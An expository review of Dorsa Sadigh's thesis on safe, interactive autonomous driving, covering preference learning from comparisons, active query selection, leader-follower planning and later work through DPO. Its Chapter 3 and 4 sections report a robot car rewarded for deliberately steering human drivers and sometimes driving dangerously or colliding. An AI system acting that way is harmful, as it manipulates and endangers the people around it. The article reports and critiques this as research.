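# Dorsa Sadigh's thesis on safe, interactive autonomy and learned human preferences

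## The thesis and the ideas it builds on

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* is the doctoral thesis that Dorsa Sadigh completed at the University of California, Berkeley, in summer 2017, before she joined the Stanford faculty. It is about how a robot can work among people whose aims it has to infer. Sadigh mentions medical and household robots, and some examples involve simulated quadrotors, but most of the thesis deals with a self-driving car that shares the road with a human driver. Sanjit Seshia and S. Shankar Sastry co-chaired the committee, and Francesco Borrelli and Anca Dragan were its other members. The first half of the thesis comes from joint work by Sadigh, Dragan, Sastry and Seshia.

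### People as moving obstacles

Autonomous cars usually predict where other drivers will go and then plan to keep out of their way. Sadigh begins the thesis by criticizing this approach. She lists three common assumptions behind the predictions, which are that the other driver is a disturbance of bounded size, that the other car will keep its current velocity, or that it will follow one of a few known paths. Under all three, the other driver moves as if nobody else were on the road. A car that plans this way will wait a long time to merge, and it will sit at an intersection with no way to wave another driver through.

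Sadigh objects to treating other drivers as obstacles because people are "intelligent agents with approximately rational strategies". A driver who sees a car edge into the lane ahead may well slow down, and a planner can take that into account. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the conference paper behind Chapter 3, calls the usual autonomous car's behaviour "defensive and opaque". *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) grants that treating drivers as obstacles is physically safe, but the approach reduces efficiency and coordination. A car that counts on other people's reactions takes on a new risk, though, because its model of those people may be wrong.

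The thesis has two parts because of that risk. Part I, on interaction-aware control, covers planning around a driver who reacts, learning what people want, and searching for human behaviour that would defeat the plan. Part II, on safe control, states precisely in temporal logic what the system must always or never do, then constructs controllers that provably comply, or that pass control to a person when no controller can.

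Some of the guarantees in Part II of the thesis rest on the simple traffic models that Part I sets out to replace. The papers Sadigh cites as examples of the bounded-disturbance and constant-velocity assumptions include those behind Chapters 8 and 9.

### Trajectories, features and weights

Most of the driving experiments take place in a simple two-dimensional simulator that shows the road from above. Volunteers drive with a steering wheel and pedals. Each car is a point mass with four state variables: position $x, y$, heading $\psi$ and speed $v$. The driver supplies a steering input $u_1$ and an acceleration $u_2$, and the car moves according to

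$$\dot x = v\cos\psi,\quad \dot y = v\sin\psi,\quad \dot\psi = v\,u_1,\quad \dot v = u_2 - \mu v,$$

where $\mu$ is a friction coefficient. There are no tyres or gears in these equations. For Part I Sadigh also assumes that the robot knows the positions and speeds of both cars exactly, so that the main thing it cannot observe is what the driver is after.

A trajectory is a finite sequence of states and actions of all the agents in the scene. To score one, Sadigh first boils it down to a few numbers, the features. The driving chapters use five:

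- Road edge: a function of the distance $d$ to the road boundary, proportional to $\exp(-c\,d^2)$, which peaks at the boundary and fades quickly away from it.
- Lane: a function of the same shape, for the distance to the middle of the lane.
- Speed: $(v - v_{\max})^2$, the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit.
- Heading: how well the car lines up with the road.
- Other car: a Gaussian bump centred on the other vehicle and stretched along that vehicle's heading, so that ten metres behind it counts as closer than ten metres to its side.

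The reward function is a weighted sum of these. If $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature values added up over the whole trajectory $\xi$, and $w$ is the list of weights, then

$$R_H(\xi) = w\cdot\Phi(\xi).$$

A negative weight on the road-edge feature keeps the car away from the edge, and a positive weight on the lane feature keeps it near the middle of the lane.

An invented example with two features can show how weights produce a ranking. A driver is behind a slow car. In trajectory A, the driver overtakes, which keeps the speed up but brings the cars close together. In trajectory B, the driver hangs back. A hurried driver puts a weight of −0.8 on the speed gap and −0.4 on closeness, while a cautious driver puts −0.3 on the speed gap and −0.9 on closeness.

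| Trajectory | Speed gap | Closeness | Score, hurried driver | Score, cautious driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overtake | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
| B: hang back | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.84 | −0.39 |

The hurried driver ranks A first and the cautious driver ranks B first, although both look at the same features of the same trajectories. This framework represents differences between people as different weights on those features.

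This approach relies heavily on the features, which the engineer picks by hand, because the robot learns only their weights. If a driver responds to something that none of the five features measures, or if the features combine other than as a sum, no choice of weights will describe that driver correctly. Sadigh acknowledges this in Chapter 6, which focuses on the possible gap between the learned reward function and the true one.

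### The noisy-choice model

People don't always pick the option that scores highest for them. The thesis allows for this with what is usually known as the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For a choice between two trajectories,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{R_H(A)}}{e^{R_H(A)} + e^{R_H(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_H(A) - R_H(B))}}.$$

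The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward. The hurried driver scores A higher by 0.32, so picks it about 58% of the time. If the difference were zero, both options would be equally likely. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) describes the same behaviour, with choices becoming more deterministic when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good.

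Chapter 5 restricts the weights to a ball of radius one because their scale does not change which trajectory a person prefers. But scale does change how noisy the person's choices are. Multiplying both of the hurried driver's weights by ten leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the probability of choosing A from 58% to 96%. In practice, then, the length of the weight vector also encodes how consistently the person answers, and the restriction limits how much consistency the model can represent.

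A deeper objection is that the formula treats all options as unrelated. Suppose A and B have equal reward, so each has a probability of one half. If we add a third trajectory that is A shifted sideways by a centimetre, each option has a probability of one third. The probability of overtaking rises from one half to two thirds, although the driver's situation hasn't changed. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this problem for human trajectories, which form a continuum, by proposing a model that accounts for the distance between trajectories as well as their rewards. The revised model explained human behaviour better in the paper's user study. The objection is weaker when a person compares just two trajectories that clearly differ, and the exponential formula is still used for such comparisons. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives it in the same form and credits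 it to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry.

### From demonstrations to weights, and from weights to plans

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Sadigh uses it to model drivers. The noisy-choice formula carries over, except that a driver at the wheel chooses among all possible sequences of actions rather than between two, so the denominator becomes an integral:

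$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\, d\tilde u_H}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $u_R$ the robot's actions and $u_H$ the driver's. The learner picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

The integral is the hard part, since the work of computing it exactly grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. The thesis takes its way round this from Levine and Koltun, who approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function, for which the integral has a closed form. Write $g$ for the slope of the total reward at the demonstrated actions, $C$ for the matrix of its second derivatives, and $d_u$ for the number of action variables. The quantity to maximise is then

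$$\tfrac12\, g^\top C^{-1} g + \tfrac12 \log|-C| - \tfrac{d_u}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

At a peak, $C$ is negative definite, so the first term is a penalty that vanishes when the slope is zero. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. Good weights therefore put the demonstration at a sharp peak. The method uses only the neighbourhood of the demonstration, so the driver need not have found the best trajectory overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route.

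Sadigh based the driver model on demonstrations from one person, who drove among simulated autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. One person's driving is weak evidence about drivers in general. Sadigh points out that real drivers vary, and in Chapter 4 the robot updates its estimate of the driver during the encounter.

The robot has a reward function too, and it chooses its actions by receding-horizon planning. It looks for the sequence of actions that maximises its total reward over the next $N$ steps, executes only the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. Sadigh uses this method because working out in advance what to do in every possible state is intractable for a nonlinear system with a person in it, and because sensors have a limited range. The drawback is that the robot doesn't account for anything more than $N$ steps ahead, and Sadigh lists a longer horizon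 among the things a version for real roads would need. The robot's reward also depends on what the driver does during those $N$ steps, so it has to predict the driver's actions each time it plans.

### Predicted and preferred driving

The thesis uses learned reward functions in two ways. In Chapters 3 and 4, they predict how a driver will act in response to the robot, and in Chapter 5 they represent how a person would like a car to act. The two uses are easy to confuse because they share the same notation and five features, but people may not want a car to drive the way they do. Sadigh opens Chapter 5 by remarking that people can only show a car "how they drive, not how they want the car to drive".

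There is some evidence that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more defensively than they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang, Dragan and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017), 15 students drove a simulated 9.6-mile track. On a later date they returned to ride as passengers in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without being told, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own. The students mostly believed they were choosing their own style. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual driving.

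The study was small, and most of its drivers were very young. When Basu and colleagues analysed the four tasks separately, only two showed a significant difference. On one task, a lane change behind a slowing car, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Still, the study shows that demonstrations are a doubtful guide to what a passenger wants.

The difference between how people drive and how they like to be driven also matters in Chapter 6, which searches for human actions that would make the robot's plan unsafe. For that search, Sadigh estimates how far a real driver may depart from the learned model by asking people to compare trajectories. In Remark 3, she concedes that the answers reveal preferences, which may not match the reward function a person follows in practice, but she accepts them as a reasonable estimate for the purpose. The simulator study gives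 some reason to worry about that estimate. If people tend to drive more aggressively than they like to be driven, a safety margin based on their preferences could leave out some of the driving that most needs checking.

Sadigh's later work does not strictly separate the two jobs either. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a plain-language overview by Sadigh, lists both demonstrations and preferences as training data for the model that predicts drivers.

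### Learning from comparisons before 2017

Learning from comparisons was already an active field when Sadigh took it up. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the motive to the difficulty of writing a reward function by hand, which takes a lot of knowledge about the task and involves design choices that affect both what the system learns and how well learning progresses. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had set out a formal framework using label ranking, a technique in which a program learns to put options in order. *APRIL* (2012), short for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning, applied active learning, in which the learner helps choose the comparisons it gets.

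Continuous motion was harder. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) observed that existing methods for continuous states and actions needed a known or estimated model of the system, and offered one that did not. Sadigh's cars have known dynamics, so the obstacle in the thesis was instead how to choose the questions. In Sadigh's account of the field, methods for choosing questions picked them from a discrete or sampled set, while researchers working on continuous, high-dimensional problems had collected comparisons passively.

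*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the conference paper behind Chapter 5, builds on label ranking, but its robot generates each pair of trajectories from scratch. A question about driving must specify where the cars start, what the other car does, and two complete trajectories that obey the equations of motion. Sadigh hypothesized that no ready-made list of questions would cover that space well.

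## Learning what a person wants by asking for comparisons

Few people can coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm well enough to demonstrate what they want it to do. Driving is easier to demonstrate, but the study by Basu and colleagues suggests that these demonstrations can be misleading. People also struggle to rate a robot's actions numerically, such as by scoring the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10. Chapter 5 of the thesis gives people the easier task of looking at two trajectories and saying which is better.

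Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters a lot. Sadigh and colleagues add that what a robot learns depends strongly on the environments and trajectories it is trained on. A program that generates its own questions can present situations that ordinary driving data rarely contain, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

### From an answer to a belief

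The robot starts by treating every set of weights in the ball of radius one as equally likely. It then shows the person a comparison query, which consists of two trajectories that share a scenario (the starting positions and the other car's actions) and differ only in how the person's own car responds.

Write $\varphi = \Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)$ for the difference between the two trajectories' features, and let the answer $I$ be $+1$ if the person prefers the first and $-1$ if they prefer the second. The noisy-choice model gives the probability of each answer, and Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief:

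$$P(I \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-I\, w\cdot\varphi)}, \qquad p(w \mid I) \propto p(w)\,P(I \mid w).$$

The plane $w\cdot\varphi = 0$ cuts the ball in two. An answer lowers the belief on one side, but not to zero, since the person may have made a mistake.

Suppose there are two features and four possible sets of weights, each with probability 0.25. The robot shows the person a pair of trajectories with $\varphi = (2, 1)$, and the person prefers the first.

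| Weights | $w\cdot\varphi$ | Probability of preferring the first | Belief after that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

After one answer, it is fairly clear that the person likes more of at least one feature, but there is still little evidence about which one.

### Choosing the next question

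Sadigh picks questions by volume removal. If the robot multiplies its belief by the probability of the answer and doesn't rescale the result, the total drops below one, and the size of the drop is the volume removed. In the example the total falls to $0.25 \times (0.88 + 0.73 + 0.12 + 0.27) = 0.5$, so the answer removes half the volume. The opposite answer would have removed half as well. In general the robot looks for the query that removes the most volume even if the less helpful answer comes back:

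$$\max_{\varphi}\ \min\{\mathbb{E}[1 - P(+1 \mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}[1 - P(-1 \mid w)]\}.$$

This can steer the robot toward a better question. Asking the same question again would now be guaranteed to remove only 0.30 of what remains, while a pair with $\varphi = (1, -2)$, which sets the two features against each other, would remove 0.50.

With five features and continuous weights, the robot can't list every possible set of weights. Instead, it draws samples from its belief with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits sets of weights in proportion to their probability, and averages over the samples. The average is a smooth function of the starting positions and every car's actions, so a standard optimiser can adjust them all to improve the question. The equations of motion constrain the optimisation, so the cars could drive both trajectories.

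Picking the best question one at a time is a greedy strategy, and a strategy that looks further ahead could do better. Sadigh proves that, given $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions, the greedy strategy removes at least $1-\varepsilon$ times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy. About three times as many questions are therefore enough to remove at least 95% as much. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes no more volume late in the series than it would have earlier.

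The theorem assumes that people answer exactly as the noisy-choice model predicts, that there is no sampling error, and that the optimiser doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. Sadigh acknowledges that no strict claim about convergence is possible in general. Even a perfect search may make little progress if the feasible trajectories don't include a good question.

### Two identical trajectories

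Another weakness of the guarantee is that it concerns volume, and removing volume is not the same as learning. Sadigh notes in the proof that the expected value of $1 - P(+1 \mid w)$ is the probability of the answer $-1$, so volume removal favours the questions whose answers the robot can least predict. Showing the same trajectory twice makes the answer unpredictable, but the robot learns nothing about the person's preferences from it.

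Bıyık, Palan, Sadigh and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this is a flaw in the rule. No query with two options can score above one half, and a pair of identical options always scores exactly that. Asking about ten identical pairs would remove more than 99.9% of the volume but leave the belief unchanged. The problem is worst at the start, because the initial belief is symmetric around zero and every possible pair therefore scores one half.

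Volume removal can also choose pairs that are too similar for a person to compare. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, at any speed up to 10 metres per second. Volume removal leads the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because that question splits the possibilities evenly, but nobody can answer it.

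Their repair is to choose the question with the largest information gain:

$$H(I) - \mathbb{E}_w\,[H(I \mid w)].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is one the person would find easy and the robot can't predict. For $\varphi = (2, 1)$ in the example, the gain is $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$ bits. For two identical trajectories it is $1 - 1 = 0$.

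The table compares four possible first questions in the example. All four point in the same direction and differ only in how far apart their two trajectories are.

| $\varphi$ | Volume removed | Volume removed, with Sadigh's shortcut | Information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| (2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| (20, 10) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

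To speed up sampling, Sadigh replaces the update with $\min(1, \exp(I\,w\cdot\varphi))$, the shortcut in the third column. This function leaves the belief unchanged where the weights agree with the answer and reduces it exponentially where they disagree. An identical pair then removes nothing, and the four questions rank in the same order as under information gain. The thesis uses one symbol for both functions, so it is unclear which one the search for queries maximises. If it is the shortcut, Sadigh's program did not have the flaw in its worst form.

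The theorem doesn't cover the shortcut, however, because its proof requires the probabilities of the two answers to add up to one, and with the shortcut they add up to more. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) use the same shortcut in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* and list the resulting error among the things their own theorem doesn't account for. Bıyık and colleagues give a different reason why volume removal had worked in practice. They think the optimiser tends to get stuck at local optima, which are often more informative than the useless global one.

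The evidence for the repair is good. In simulations with 100 random sets of weights per task, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on all four tasks. On the driving task, it cut the average number of wrong answers from 5.3 to 3.5. Bıyık and colleagues then tested the two rules on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

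The new rule takes about as much computation as the old one. It also lets the robot stop asking when even the best remaining question would burden the person more than its information is worth. But it depends just as much on the noisy-choice model, since the robot uses that model to judge which questions a person will find easy.

### The thesis's own tests

Sadigh ran the main experiment on simulated drivers, which compared pairs of trajectories using true weights hidden from the robot. She measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the robot's sampled weights and the true ones. The average starts at 0 and reaches 1 when all the sampled weights point the same way as the true ones.

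Volume removal with synthesised queries beat two alternatives. The non-active version picked a scenario at random, drew two sets of weights from the current belief, and showed the best trajectory for each. The non-synthesis version chose the best question from a sampled set. The paired tests gave $t(1999) = 122.4$ against the non-active version and $35.4$ against the non-synthesis version. These values are large partly because each test has 2,000 pairs of measurements. Dividing them by the square root of 2,000 gives average advantages of about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, so choosing questions actively mattered much more than constructing them from scratch.

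A variant of the experiment supports that reading. Sadigh let the algorithms pick any feature difference, without finding two real trajectories that produced it. Actively choosing questions still helped, but synthesizing them no longer did. A sampled set can cover five feature differences well, and searching a list doesn't get stuck at local optima. The case for synthesis depends on how hard it is to find good questions among trajectories that cars can drive.

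In the study with real people, each participant answered ten questions, and learning started from the same reference distribution over the weights for everyone. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, behaviour produced by the learned weights, a slightly altered version of them, and a heavily altered version. They preferred the learned weights, but most of them ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh concludes that the study doesn't show people can personalise a car this way, and blames the features and the simulator.

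The study's design may also explain this. Ten answers provide at most ten bits of information, which is not much to move people's learned weights away from a shared starting point. Participants also did not rate the starting weights, so their preference for the learned ones could partly reflect a sensible starting point.

### What later researchers kept

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) generate ten questions at a time so that the person doesn't have to wait while the robot works out each one. The ten best questions tend to be nearly identical, so the paper's most elaborate method takes the 200 most promising candidates, finds the two most alike, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left. The guarantee is much weaker than for questions generated one at a time, because the proof relies on only one question in each batch to remove any volume.

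The same paper replaces synthesis with a search through half a million pairs of trajectories sampled in advance. It also fixes the other car's actions to make the trajectories more realistic. Bıyık and colleagues also searched a list of half a million in 2019. So later work kept active choice but dropped synthesis, as one might have expected from the thesis's own numbers.

Erdem Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), credits volume removal to Sadigh and describes later work that built on it. Some of this work uses demonstrations to set the initial belief and comparisons to refine it. Other work lets people give more information in each answer by moving a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory, ranking several trajectories, or adding labels such as "bad" and "good". The thesis also describes an alternative rule for choosing questions,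 based on regret.

The weighted sum of hand-picked features has proved harder to replace. Bıyık explains that a Bayesian learner struggles when the reward function has many parameters, which limits the learner to simple reward functions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, avoid a fixed form by using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) learns extra features from people's answers. To keep its questions realistic, it shows trajectories that are optimal for different sampled weights, as did the non-active method that Sadigh compared with her own.

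*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on this framework. It keeps the linear reward, the unit ball and information gain but changes the starting belief. The robot first learns from demonstrations and infers which features the person attended to. It keeps what it learned about those features, resets its belief about the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It also explains to the person which features to focus on when answering. In simulation, the new starting belief did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when questions were few. In a user study, both the starting belief and the explanations significantly improved what the robot learned. The method assumes that people who hear an explanation ignore every other feature. The simulated people are programmed to do this, so the user study is the more convincing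 test of the explanations.

Recent work has also returned to designing the scenario. *CRED* (2026) optimises each question's environment together with its trajectories, and uses information gain to choose between questions. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), reports that with ten simulated users, the error in the learned reward was 84% and 97% lower than the best rival's on two navigation tasks. The effect on behaviour was much smaller, with the share of correct actions rising by five percentage points on one task and by one on the other, where it had started at about 90%. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) returns to constructing questions in a continuous space, and uses them to tune the controller of a simulated mobile robot.

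The approach has also spread beyond robots. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes. Its method picks the question that is most informative about the treatment effect of interest, so clinicians don't have to answer questions about preferences that wouldn't change the estimate.

### Comparisons at a larger scale

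The best-known paper on learning from comparisons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), appeared within weeks of Sadigh's. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. They used the same formula as Sadigh for the probability of an answer, but a neural network computed the reward, with no hand-picked features in the Atari games, and the clips came from the agent's own behaviour as it learned. They also used hundreds or thousands of comparisons, while Sadigh asked each person ten questions.

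Their way of choosing questions is also rougher. They train several reward networks and pick the pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most. This rule never favours a pair of identical clips, since every network would give each clip a probability of one half. But they call the rule a crude approximation and report that it made the results worse on some tasks. They say that choosing questions by the expected value of the information would be ideal, and leave that to future work.

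The timing and the shared formula, which is decades older than either paper, suggest parallel work more than influence. Christiano and colleagues trace their approach to earlier papers by Akrour and by Wilson, and they don't mention Sadigh in their discussion of related work.

It is also the link to language models. Developers commonly fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then train the language model to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the separate reward model. If $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart, then the reward that $\pi$ implicitly maximises for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

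$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that substituting this into the comparison formula lets developers train the model on preferences directly. The term $Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for both responses to a prompt and the formula depends only on the difference in their rewards.

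This method takes its comparisons as given, so it doesn't address Sadigh's main concern, which is choosing what to ask next. Applying information gain to a neural reward model requires a belief over possibly millions of network parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the information-gain rule from Bıyık's work but makes the problem manageable by keeping a belief over only a small subspace of the parameters.

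## Planning a car's moves around a driver who reacts

Once the robot has estimated a driver's weights, it must still predict how that driver will respond to each action it might take, while the driver guesses what the robot will do. Chapter 3 of the thesis models this as a two-player game in which each side has its own reward function and can't observe the other's.

Sadigh then does not try to solve the game. Solving it would take too much computation even with discrete states and actions, and no known method handled continuous ones. The solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own, and it isn't clear which equilibrium to select. People also don't compute equilibria in everyday tasks like driving.

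### A driver who responds to the robot's plan

In the simpler model, the driver guesses the robot's next few moves from what it has done so far, treats that guess as fixed, and chooses the best response. Sadigh then assumes that the guess is exactly right, on the grounds that a driver can extrapolate another car's course over a short horizon. The driver's actions become a function of the robot's plan, and the robot chooses its plan accordingly:

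$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big).$$

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. The model assumes that the driver maximises reward perfectly, without the noise that Sadigh allows for when learning the reward weights. She concedes that the model would not work against an adversary.

To improve its plan, the robot needs to know how a small change in the plan would alter the driver's response. There is no formula for $u_H^*$, but at the best response the slope of $R_H$ with respect to the driver's actions is zero, and it has to stay zero as the plan changes. Differentiating that condition, a technique called implicit differentiation, gives the reaction:

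$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

The slope of the robot's own reward then has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The second part is what the robot gains or loses through the driver's reaction. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle leaves this part out. A standard optimiser follows the combined slope uphill, so it may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

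An invented example with one number for each car shows the difference. Let $r$ be how far the robot edges towards the driver's lane and $h$ the driver's speed, in arbitrary units. The driver's reward is $-(h-1)^2 - (h+r)^2$. The first term favours a speed of 1, and the second penalises speed more the further the robot edges over. The driver's best response is $h = (1-r)/2$, so the driver slows by half a unit for each unit the robot edges over. The formula gives this rate without solving for $h$. The reward's second derivative in $h$ is −4 and its mixed derivative in $h$ and $r$ is −2, so the rate is $-(-2)/(-4) = -1/2$.

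The robot's reward is now $-h^2 - r^2$, which favors getting the driver to slow down but penalizes the robot for leaving its own lane.

| Robot's assumption | Robot's choice of $r$ | Driver's speed $h$ | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's speed is fixed | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| The driver reacts, and does | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| The driver reacts, but doesn't | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.29 |

The last row shows the risk of planning this way. If the driver ignores the robot, the robot does worse than if it had not tried to influence the driver.

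### Moving drivers on purpose

Sadigh tested the planner by rewarding the robot for changing the driver's behaviour. The control robot had a reward function much like the one learned for the driver, which rewards speed and penalises collisions. The experimental robot's reward function had an extra term for the desired effect, such as minus the square of the driver's speed to slow the driver down. Ten people, eight of them men, drove with both robots in the simulator.

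| Desired effect | What the robot did | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the driver down | Merged in front | $F(1,160) = 228.54$ |
| Move the driver left or right | Blocked two of the three lanes | $F(2,227) = 55.58$ |
| Get the driver to cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | $\chi^2(1,129) = 106.41$ |

All three effects were in the intended direction and highly significant. The large second numbers in the brackets come from repeated measurements of the same ten people, so they don't show how other drivers would react. Sadigh also plotted the participants' driving beside that of a simulated driver who followed the model perfectly. The participants moved in the intended direction but took different paths from the simulated driver.

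The study is better evidence for the planner than for the driver model. Most people brake when a car pulls in front of them, and a planner with a much cruder model of the driver could exploit that too. Comparing the robot with a hand-written manoeuvre would have been a harder test. But the optimisation did find manoeuvres without anyone having to write them, such as backing up at an intersection to get the other driver to go first.

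### Probing for the type of driver

Some drivers would never brake for a merging car. In Chapter 4, the robot therefore holds a belief $b$ over a few candidate sets of weights and updates it as it watches the driver:

$$b_{t+1}(w) \propto b_t(w)\,P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, w).$$

The probability on the right comes from the noisy-choice model. Ideally the robot would choose its actions by considering everything it might learn later, but that problem is intractable. Earlier methods planned with the current belief and learned only from whatever the driver happened to do. Sadigh instead adds information gain to the robot's reward, where $H$ is again entropy:

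$$r_R^{\text{new}} = r_R + \lambda\,\big[H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})\big].$$

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that a driver is attentive or distracted. If it stays in its lane, both types carry on as before, so it learns nothing. If it nudges into the driver's lane, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. Seeing the driver brake raises the probability of "attentive" from 0.50 to 0.82, and seeing no reaction lowers it to 0.11. The nudge yields 0.40 bits of information on average. If nudging lowers the robot's ordinary reward by 0.2, the robot will nudge when $\lambda$, the weight on information, is above about 0.5.

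Sadigh set $\lambda$ by experiment. She obtained the distracted type by lowering the learned driver model's weights on avoiding collisions. With these two types, the robot came up with three probes, which were nudging into the driver's lane on a highway, braking in front of the driver, and inching into an intersection. In another simulation, the robot had to find out whether a driver wanted to merge, so it slowed down and moved aside to make room. The driver then merged sooner, even though the robot was not rewarded for helping.

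In the user study, eight people aged 21 to 26 drove while either watching the road or playing a game on a phone. Two robots estimated whether each driver was attentive, one by probing and the other only by watching. Averaged over both robots, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing robot's estimates were significantly more accurate for both groups. When it learned that a driver was distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed out of the intersection.

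Because the robot considers only two types of driver, it can misread people who fit neither. If an attentive driver sees the nudge and refuses to give way, the robot would wrongly conclude that the driver is distracted. Backing off is still the safe response, whether the driver is distracted or refusing to give way.

Sadigh also reports failures in these experiments. The robot's ordinary reward, which traded safety off against reaching its goal, sometimes led it to drive dangerously close to the other car, collide, leave the road, or weave within its lane. Safety is one term in the reward's sum, so a large enough gain in the other terms can outweigh it.

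### Checking the driver model against real traffic

The thesis never compares its driver model with ordinary traffic. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the model and fitted it to 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. The fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them, apparently because it kept moving toward solutions that rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed.

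That left 3,279 fitted models. Each drove from the starting point of the lane change it had been fitted to, and was given the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. Only 40.2% changed lanes, though every human driver had. Another 18.1% stayed behind the car in front, 26.7% collided with another vehicle and 15.0% left the road.

Siebinga and colleagues trace many of the collisions to the feature that measures closeness to other cars. A person who changes lanes in traffic passes close to other vehicles, and the model can fit this behavior only by learning a low weight for closeness. The penalty for approaching the car in front is then so small that the model stays in its lane and hits that car. The researchers suggest replacing distance with time to collision, which also depends on how fast the gap is closing.

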